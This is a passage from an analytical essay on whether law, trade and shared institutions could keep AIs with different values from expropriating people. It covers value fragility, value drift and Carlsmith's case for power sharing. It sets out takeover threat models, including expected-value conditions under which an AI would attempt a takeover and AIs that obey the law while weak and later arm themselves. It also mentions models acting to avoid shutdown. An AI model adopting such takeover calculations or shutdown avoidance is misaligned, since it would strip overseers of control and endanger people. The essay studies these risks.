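Fear of being expropriated next would not restrain a single AI that had quickly surpassed everyone else, or a group of AIs that could coordinate perfectly. Assadi estimates a 5 to 10 percent chance that software progress alone will cause an explosion in AI capabilities. Anyone who thinks this is much more likely should be less confident that property rights will keep the peace.

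### Weak groups that kept or lost their property

Conquerors have not always taken everything. Assadi gives several examples in the essay and the interview:

| Weaker group | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aztec royal family | Became Spanish nobility | Made Mexico easier to govern |
| Some Indian royal houses | Kept their lands under British rule, until 1948 | Helped Britain to govern |
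| Chinese farmers under the Mongols | Paid taxes and kept farming | Taxes were worth more than pasture |
| Cherokees | Lost their land despite treaties | Settlers wanted the land |
| Tasmanians | Almost all died after British settlement | No shared law, and a huge gap in power |

As Assadi tells it, the Mongol conquerors planned to kill the Chinese and graze animals on their land, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them that taxing the farmers would be better.

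These cases support Assadi's claim that total expropriation is less common than people often think. But the groups that kept their property were mostly useful to their conquerors, as taxpayers or as local rulers. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how AIs would treat people who could offer them nothing.

The Cherokees' experience is more worrying. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, so that they would need much less land and the United States could acquire the rest. The Cherokees did so and adopted a government similar to the American one. Settlers invaded their territory anyway, and President Andrew Jackson's administration broke US treaties with the Cherokees and removed them to what is now Oklahoma.

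Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and fought harder. Perhaps so, but the United States kept the land, and white Americans did not stop investing for fear of losing their own farms. A society can apparently take property from one clearly marked group while everyone else's remains secure. The Cherokees had also adopted much of their neighbours' way of life, but sharing institutions didn't save them.

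Assadi regards the colonisation of Tasmania as the closest parallel to what people fear from AI. Rising seas had cut the island off for about 12,000 years, and its people had no central authority that the British could negotiate with. Most Tasmanians died in the fighting or in exile, though some people of Tasmanian descent survive. Assadi thinks AIs and people would be in a better position because they would share a legal system before the gap in power became so wide. This is a good reason to set up shared institutions early, but it doesn't show that they would last once the gap had opened.

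### Humans and posthumans

Writers on genetic engineering had a similar dispute before most of this debate about AI. In 2002 the legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed treating human cloning and all inheritable genetic modification as crimes against humanity. They feared that scientists would create a new "posthuman" species whose members might regard ordinary people as "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary people might foresee this and attack first. Fear could therefore lead to violence even if neither side began with hostile values. In *Creating superhumans, disrupting human nature*, Kornienko (2025) recently revisited whether genome editing could endanger the human species.

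Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) replied to Annas and colleagues that societies always face some risk that one group will decide to enslave or kill another, and that they have built laws and institutions to prevent it. These already protect people with severe disabilities who live among others of exceptional strength or intelligence. Bostrom also doubted that there would be two separate species. He thought people would more likely have many different degrees of enhancement, with no obvious line along which to divide into armies.

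Bostrom pointed out that the tallest 90 percent of the population could already unite and kill the shortest 10 percent. They don't, so a well-organised society can survive even though many possible majorities could destroy the rest. Barnett similarly says that genetically engineered people would probably become cleverer than everyone else without trying to overthrow the government.

These replies are persuasive about modest enhancements. Tall and short people belong to the same families, need each other's work and would be horrified by the killing. Enhanced people would probably have unenhanced parents and friends too. AIs might have none of these ties, and the division between machines and biological people would be much easier to see than a few centimetres of height.

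Bostrom himself made an exception for beings so powerful that one of them, or a small group, could take over the planet. He did not think ordinary law was enough for them. Anyone who wanted to create one would have to make sure it had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies.

### An agent that wants people dead

Police and courts often prevent murder without changing what would-be murderers want. They can do this because society is much stronger than any one murderer, and because most would-be murderers have something to lose. A legal system can also tolerate hostile beliefs while punishing hostile acts. For example, it can let members of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement argue for a world without people and still punish anyone who bombs a fertility clinic.

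Property rights would do less to restrain an AI with opposed values. Assadi admits there is probably "no negotiating" with an AI that has the goals of Jeffrey Dahmer, an American serial killer. He told Filan that an AI would also be dangerous if it saw people as Jackson saw Native Americans, even if it had property rights. Such an AI might obey the law while it was weak, and use its wages to buy land and weapons or to campaign against the laws that protected people. A government could refuse rights to hostile AIs, but it would first have to identify them, and Grace argued that people can judge an AI's conduct much more easily than its values.

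Law could still help by giving other AIs a reason to defend people. Suppose these AIs would lose 5 units of value if an attack on people weakened the legal system, but only 3 by stopping the attack. They would stop it even if they cared nothing for people. If they would lose 8 by stopping it, they would do better to let it happen and agree that people had been a special case. AIs that also valued human survival at 4 units would still intervene, because they would stand to lose 9 if they let the attack happen.

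## How much difference in values is too much?

Law and trade may keep the peace between agents that want different things, but a peaceful future can still be worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a future shaped by slightly wrong values would contain almost nothing worth having. His critics reply that by this standard people should also fear their own descendants and perhaps their neighbours.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks value is fragile

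In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that human values have many parts, and that losing a single important one could make the whole future worthless. He describes three minds that share nearly everything people care about:

- A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and repeats it for ever.
- A mind that wants good feelings, but doesn't mind whether they match reality, enjoys the feeling of having helped a friend without helping anyone.
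- A mind that puts no value on conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky isn't sure that this one is possible.)

He doesn't object to a strange future, and if things go well, he expects a civilisation of beings whose pleasures and life stories no human alive today could understand. But he thinks people who look forward to such a civilisation are assuming that it would contain variety, discovery and joy, and that an agent won't create these unless it values them. He usually contrasts this civilisation with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI wouldn't realise that its goal was pointless and choose a better one, because it would judge any new goal by how many paperclips resulted.

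Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent doesn't need anything like boredom. An agent that never tried anything new would miss better options, but most goals call for only a limited amount of exploration. After that, the agent does best by repeating the best option it has found.

It is less clear how small a difference would be fatal. Yudkowsky has written that if someone took an exact description of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the result would fall rapidly. But as Katja Grace has pointed out, his examples are unusual kinds of slight difference. Each removes a whole component of human values, which is a bigger change than it sounds. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says that people might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only these. Such aliens could still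 differ from humans in many other ways.

### How optimisation squeezes out what it ignores

Suppose an agent divides 100 units of resources between comfort, C, and variety, V, and people value the result at √(C × V). The best division is 50 units of each, which has a value of 50. An AI that cares only about comfort would put all 100 units into it, so people would have twice as much comfort as they would have chosen, but they would value the result at zero.

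| What the AI does | C | V | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants what people want | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ignores variety, but has to leave 40 units for it | 60 | 40 | 49 |
| Gives variety 10% of the weight | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| Gives variety 1% of the weight | 99 | 1 | 10 |
| Ignores variety and faces no limits | 100 | 0 | 0 |

An AI that undervalues variety does much less damage than one that ignores it, and outside limits can make even the second kind nearly harmless. The result also depends on multiplying C by V. If people valued the future at √C + √V instead, one of pure comfort would still be worth 71 percent of the best one. Yudkowsky's claim therefore requires that some parts of value can't make up for the loss of others. That is very plausible for consciousness, since happiness requires someone to feel it, but less obvious for boredom.

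The general argument for fragility comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Two sets of values can agree about nearly all ordinary choices, but a very powerful agent has far more options, and the one that scores highest on the first set may be no better than a random one on the second. Carlsmith says this argument isn't airtight, and that someone would need to explain when and why the two sets stop agreeing.

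Yudkowsky's conclusion also assumes that an agent optimises extremely hard, controls nearly everything, and can't be corrected. It doesn't assume mass killing, because the comfort-loving AI could keep everyone alive in identical comfortable rooms and still cause an existential catastrophe on the wide definition.

### Hanson on values that drift without AI

Hanson thinks people who fear AI mostly fear changes the future would bring anyway. His essay *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023) starts from a puzzling gap between AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) in a study by Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock. The median expert gave a 3.9 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Hanson had heard that the two groups also discussed nuclear weapons, bioterrorism and climate change, and that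 such a large gap remained after long discussion only on AI.

Hanson then recorded conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people. He concluded that the best single explanation for their disagreements was how strongly each person sided with humans against AIs. People who strongly favour their own race or nation tend to think badly of outsiders' motives and to see outsiders as all alike. He thinks those who side most with humans view AIs the same way, expecting them to be selfish, deceptive and good at uniting in revolt.

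Hanson thinks these people also overlook how much human values change. Value drift is change in a population's values over time that doesn't come from better reasoning. Hanson thinks reason has had only a modest influence on past changes in values, and he expects the changes to speed up. If culture changed fifty times as fast, twenty years would bring a thousand years of change, and people would live to meet descendants whose values shocked them. Those descendants might deceive their elders, take their property or even kill them, without any help from AI. Hanson expects early AIs to share many human values, because companies will build them to do human jobs and to make people comfortable. After that, he expects AI values to drift as human values do.

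Hanson's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) traces the fear to instincts that evolved for dealing with powerful rivals. He argues that AIs are descendants, not rivals, and that fighting one's descendants for being strange is "a huge evolutionary mistake". This argument is weak because AIs don't carry human genes and people have no duty to want what evolution favours. If they did, using contraception would be a mistake too.

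Hanson thinks his opponents' opinions about AI cluster together because partiality drives them, though he accepts that the opinions can also cause the partiality. His diagnosis is hard to confirm, because a single factual belief could produce the same cluster. Someone who thinks training gives AIs alien goals has reason to expect deception and revolt, however they feel about machines.

Whether drift is bad also depends on what changes. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts an exchange between Grace and Hanson. Grace is happy to start liking different foods, but she wants to go on having food she likes. When Hanson asks for an example of a change worth fearing, she suggests AIs that only want to make a profit. Hanson answers that people already want profit. Grace thinks people want it mostly as a means to other things, such as being liked. An AI that wanted profit as a final value would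 pursue it without caring about those other things.

### Which differences deserve fear

Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's charge in three steps:

1. Worried people fear future AIs more than future humans, because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone and more likely to create a worthless future.
2. Neither of these things is true.
3. So the extra fear is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

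The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Carlsmith first replies that some differences are dangerous. Suppose Bob, unlike his neighbours, is willing to murder. If he gains power, they have good reason to fear this difference and to try to control him. People have often mistaken harmless strangers for murderers, so they should judge carefully, but tolerance doesn't require them to ignore a real murderer. Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky and those who agree with him are not prejudiced against AIs for being machines, since they don't care what a mind is made of and would generally care about a conscious AI's welfare.

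His second reply is that drift in human values is no reason to worry less about AI. If our values really will drift until our descendants build a world that we would find horrifying even after careful thought, we have reason to worry more about our descendants as well.

Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. We are, but Carlsmith points out that nearly any agent is glad to have been created with the values it has. If people carelessly created beings that wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would be grateful too. It is more useful to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad. Perhaps Aristotle, who defended slavery, would have changed his mind if someone had explained what was wrong with it. If so, forcing later generations to keep slaves would have been a mistake by his own standards. This comforting answer assumes that better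 reasoning changed people's minds about slavery, but Hanson doubts that reason had much to do with such changes.

Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the Greeks would be, but he shares some of Hanson's discomfort with controlling the values of future people. Choosing which kind of being to create differs from brainwashing one that already exists, but Carlsmith concedes that current AI training comes closer to brainwashing because it reshapes an existing system.

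### If small differences are fatal, other people fail too

Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) extends the fragility argument from AIs to people. If an AI with slightly wrong values would make the future worthless, so would a person with slightly different values who gained the same power. Yudkowsky's examples of worthless futures include endlessly repeated bliss and wonderful experiences that aren't real, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with such futures. Classical and negative utilitarians think in very similar ways and often belong to the same online communities, but at the extreme, classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians want an empty one. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different definitions of pleasure might regard each other's ideal universe as a waste.

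Someone who believed all this would trust nobody else with the future. They couldn't even trust themselves after reading a new book or falling in love, since their values might have shifted slightly. The only safe plan would be to seize absolute power immediately, and everyone else would have the same reason to do so. Carlsmith says neither he nor Yudkowsky holds this view, but he thinks some assumptions behind the fear of AI lead towards it.

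One response is that nearly all humans would agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. People do have similar brains and upbringings, but we can't tell from the Goodhart's law argument how similar two agents need to be.

Sharing power is another option. The bargaining model of war suggests that even two groups that see each other's ideal future as worthless can do better by dividing resources than by fighting over them, if each can trust the other to respect the division. The case for seizing control therefore depends at least as much on the risk that the other group will break the agreement as on differences in values.

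### The objection from population growth

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Barnett agrees that people may fare badly if every powerful agent is indifferent to them. But he rejects the stronger claim that each additional powerful agent with different values makes things worse. If humans also differ in their ultimate values, population growth adds agents with different aims and reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet Barnett doubts that he would be better off, even from a selfish standpoint, in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. He is equally doubtful that a world of 8 billion humans would be better for him than one of 80 billion human-level agents, 90 percent of them AIs.

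People can gain from growth even as their share of the world shrinks. If the population grows tenfold and invention and trade increase total output twentyfold, the average person's share falls by 90 percent but their income doubles. This works as long as newcomers add more than they take. Barnett accepts that AIs might be an exception if they were warlike, stayed outside human culture or naturally united against people. Human newcomers also usually care a little about others, and a population boom made up entirely of people who would rob and kill whenever it was safe would leave nearly everyone worse off.

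Barnett's objection is good against the view that a difference in values is dangerous in itself. It is much weaker against Yudkowsky, who worries about agents powerful enough to take nearly everything. No newborn baby has that much power, and neither do 7 billion of them with conflicting plans.

### Carlsmith's case for making room

Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser) separates two fears that people often combine into one fear of AIs with the wrong values. The first is that AIs will kill people, take their property and overthrow their governments. The second is that AIs will gain most of the power and use the future's resources for something worthless. Existing morality clearly condemns the first kind of behaviour and permits force in self-defence, but it offers much less guidance on the second.

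To show the difference, Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend their spare money on making paperclips. Their neighbours might find this odd, but a tolerant society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. Now suppose they are also unusually clever and productive. Their work makes everyone else richer, and within a few decades they become the most powerful group in the world without breaking any laws. They leave everyone else safe and comfortable, then turn nearly all the galaxies within reach into paperclips.

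Carlsmith would regard this as a catastrophic waste, but he compares it to losing a race to settle empty land, which doesn't justify the violence people may use against an invader. The more differences in values people accept as grounds for force, the more they will have to choose between constant conflict and making everyone the same.

The imaginary paperclip lovers differ from Clippy in what Carlsmith calls niceness, which means giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it. He cites an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens with cruel customs. They agreed that a nice person wouldn't just slaughter the aliens to escape. In the small model, niceness makes w positive for anyone who wants to live. It doesn't require helping sadists or letting people torture others in their own homes.

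Yudkowsky thinks niceness is specific to evolved creatures and would not arise in AIs by default. If he is right, Carlsmith's essay is a better guide to how people should treat AIs than to how AIs will treat people. Carlsmith thinks people should sometimes share power with AIs whose values differ from theirs. Yudkowsky once suggested that the programmers of a fully controllable superintelligence should tell it to do what all of humanity would want on reflection, because keeping the future for themselves would be unfair, even if they preferred the result. Carlsmith asks why this fairness should stop at humans if people already share the world with intelligent AIs that have moral claims. If the programmers could exclude those AIs for having different values, they could exclude most of humanity for the same reason.

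Sharing power might also make people safer. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and a future run by humans at x. On average, it gains from attempting a takeover if its chance of success is greater than x. If value is as fragile for the AI as it is for people, x might be 0.01, and a 2 percent chance of success would be enough to make an attempt worthwhile. If people guaranteed the AI a share of the future that raised x to 0.6, and the AI believed them, it would hold back unless its chance of success was above 60 percent.

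Carlsmith admits that niceness isn't enough for a good future. Everyone could respect everyone else's property while love, joy and even consciousness gradually disappeared, because nobody with power cared about them. People who do care need enough power to preserve these things.

### When an unaligned AI's future would be worth something

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has asked which AIs would still do something worthwhile with the future if people failed to give them human values and lost control. He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it the world than take a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor's future must be worth at least 90 percent as much as an aligned AI's.

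Perhaps few AIs would meet that standard, but a future can fall short of it and still have some value. Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25 percent of the value lost if alignment failed. He thought further reflection could change his estimate to anything from zero to over 90 percent.

Christiano warns that an AI can deserve kindness without wanting anything good. A conscious AI might be able to suffer, which would be a reason to protect it, and still want to fill the galaxies with something pointless. He thinks an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit is just as realistic as AIs making some strange new kind of art, which is what people who think of AIs as children imagine. He also worries that companies will train AIs to seem sympathetic, so that anyone who doubts the value of the AIs' goals will look heartless.

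Even so, Christiano believes some unaligned AIs would be good successors. His most promising candidate is a civilisation that evolved in a computer simulation, under conditions like those that produced humans, and that has shown itself to be kind. Nobody knows how to create one. He would still much prefer an aligned AI, because it would give people time to think before they did anything irreversible. Unlike successionists, he treats a good successor as a fallback rather than the goal.

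*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, which responds to Christiano, argues that many people undervalue such futures because they picture a paperclip maximiser. The evidence for this is a Twitter poll, which is weak, but a paperclip maximiser is a misleading picture of AIs that learn from human writing. Their values could be wrong in many ways and still include some curiosity or affection. In the example of comfort and variety, even a 10 percent weight on variety saved 60 percent of the value.

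### How alien are trained values?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives, and that the world it most wants would be worthless to people. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined Anthropic, doubts that the drives will be quite so strange.

Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training with evolution, which rewarded people for spreading their genes but left them wanting other things. Carlsmith answers that evolution couldn't have made early humans want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. Language models learn what people mean by honesty and helpfulness early in their training, so developers can build on those concepts. Fairly simple methods have also produced good behaviour that mostly carries over to new situations. Carlsmith complains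 that pessimists count each strange incident as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the far more common good behaviour as evidence that it is easy.

When models misbehave, he finds that they mostly pursue aims people can recognise, such as finishing a task, acting out a character or avoiding shutdown. He has seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a truly alien goal. He still thinks it quite plausible that current models have alien motives, and says that some published records of their reasoning gave him a creepy sense of a strange mind.

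*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that people can now convey both their words and their actual preferences to computers, and that most discussion from before about 2022 is therefore out of date. This answers the old worry that a machine would take a wish too literally, as in the story of King Midas, but an AI can understand a wish without sharing it. The model that Betley's team trained on insecure code suggested that the woman who was fed up with her husband poison him, though it presumably understood that she hadn't asked for that.

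Carlsmith's most important argument is that an AI's values don't have to be exactly right unless it is going to rule the world without correction. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. An honest accountant won't steal from a client even if the two have different hopes for the future. An AI's reasons for refusing to seize power could be much odder than the accountant's reasons for not stealing. Image-recognition systems make some mistakes that no human would make, yet many are reliable enough to use.

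This approach can work even if an AI's motives are odd, but it leaves little room for failure. If an AI has 1,000 real opportunities to take over and independently refuses each with a probability of 99.9 percent, it has only about a 37 percent chance of refusing them all. Developers would therefore have to limit these opportunities as well as train the AI to refuse them. Carlsmith himself says it is extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power, and he would want to move quickly to something safer.

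### How concentrated is power, and how hard does anyone optimise?

Dividing power helps only if some of it goes to agents with the right values. Suppose ten agents control 10 units each, and one cares about both comfort and variety. That agent creates 5 units of each, which people value at 5, or a tenth of the best possible future. If none of the ten cares about variety, the future is worth zero, as it would be under a single ruler who didn't care about variety. Carlsmith makes the same point about a universe that AIs have divided between staples and thumbtacks.

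Hanson and Barnett expect power to remain spread among many agents, some of them human or humanlike. Yudkowsky expects AIs to become so much stronger than people that any bargain the AIs strike with each other will leave people out. They disagree mostly about how suddenly AI will pull ahead and how easily AIs will cooperate. Chatbots' current behaviour is poor evidence about either question.

The last of the disputed assumptions is that powerful agents will optimise as hard as they can. People often don't. Someone who loves comfort buys a good sofa and stops, and an AI might be satisfied as easily. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that training could well produce motives of this kind, such as wanting a high score from whatever grades the AI's work. Developers could give the AI that score, as long as they hadn't caught it behaving dangerously and doing so didn't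 make it less useful or more ambitious.

If an AI already had 99 percent of what it wanted, it would gain from attempting a takeover only if its chance of success was above 99 percent. That would strongly restrain an AI that might lose, but not one that was certain to win. An AI with mostly modest desires could also want the galaxies if just one of its desires was unlimited. And even if most AIs were easily satisfied, the few that weren't would have more reason to keep acquiring resources, and might eventually own most of them.
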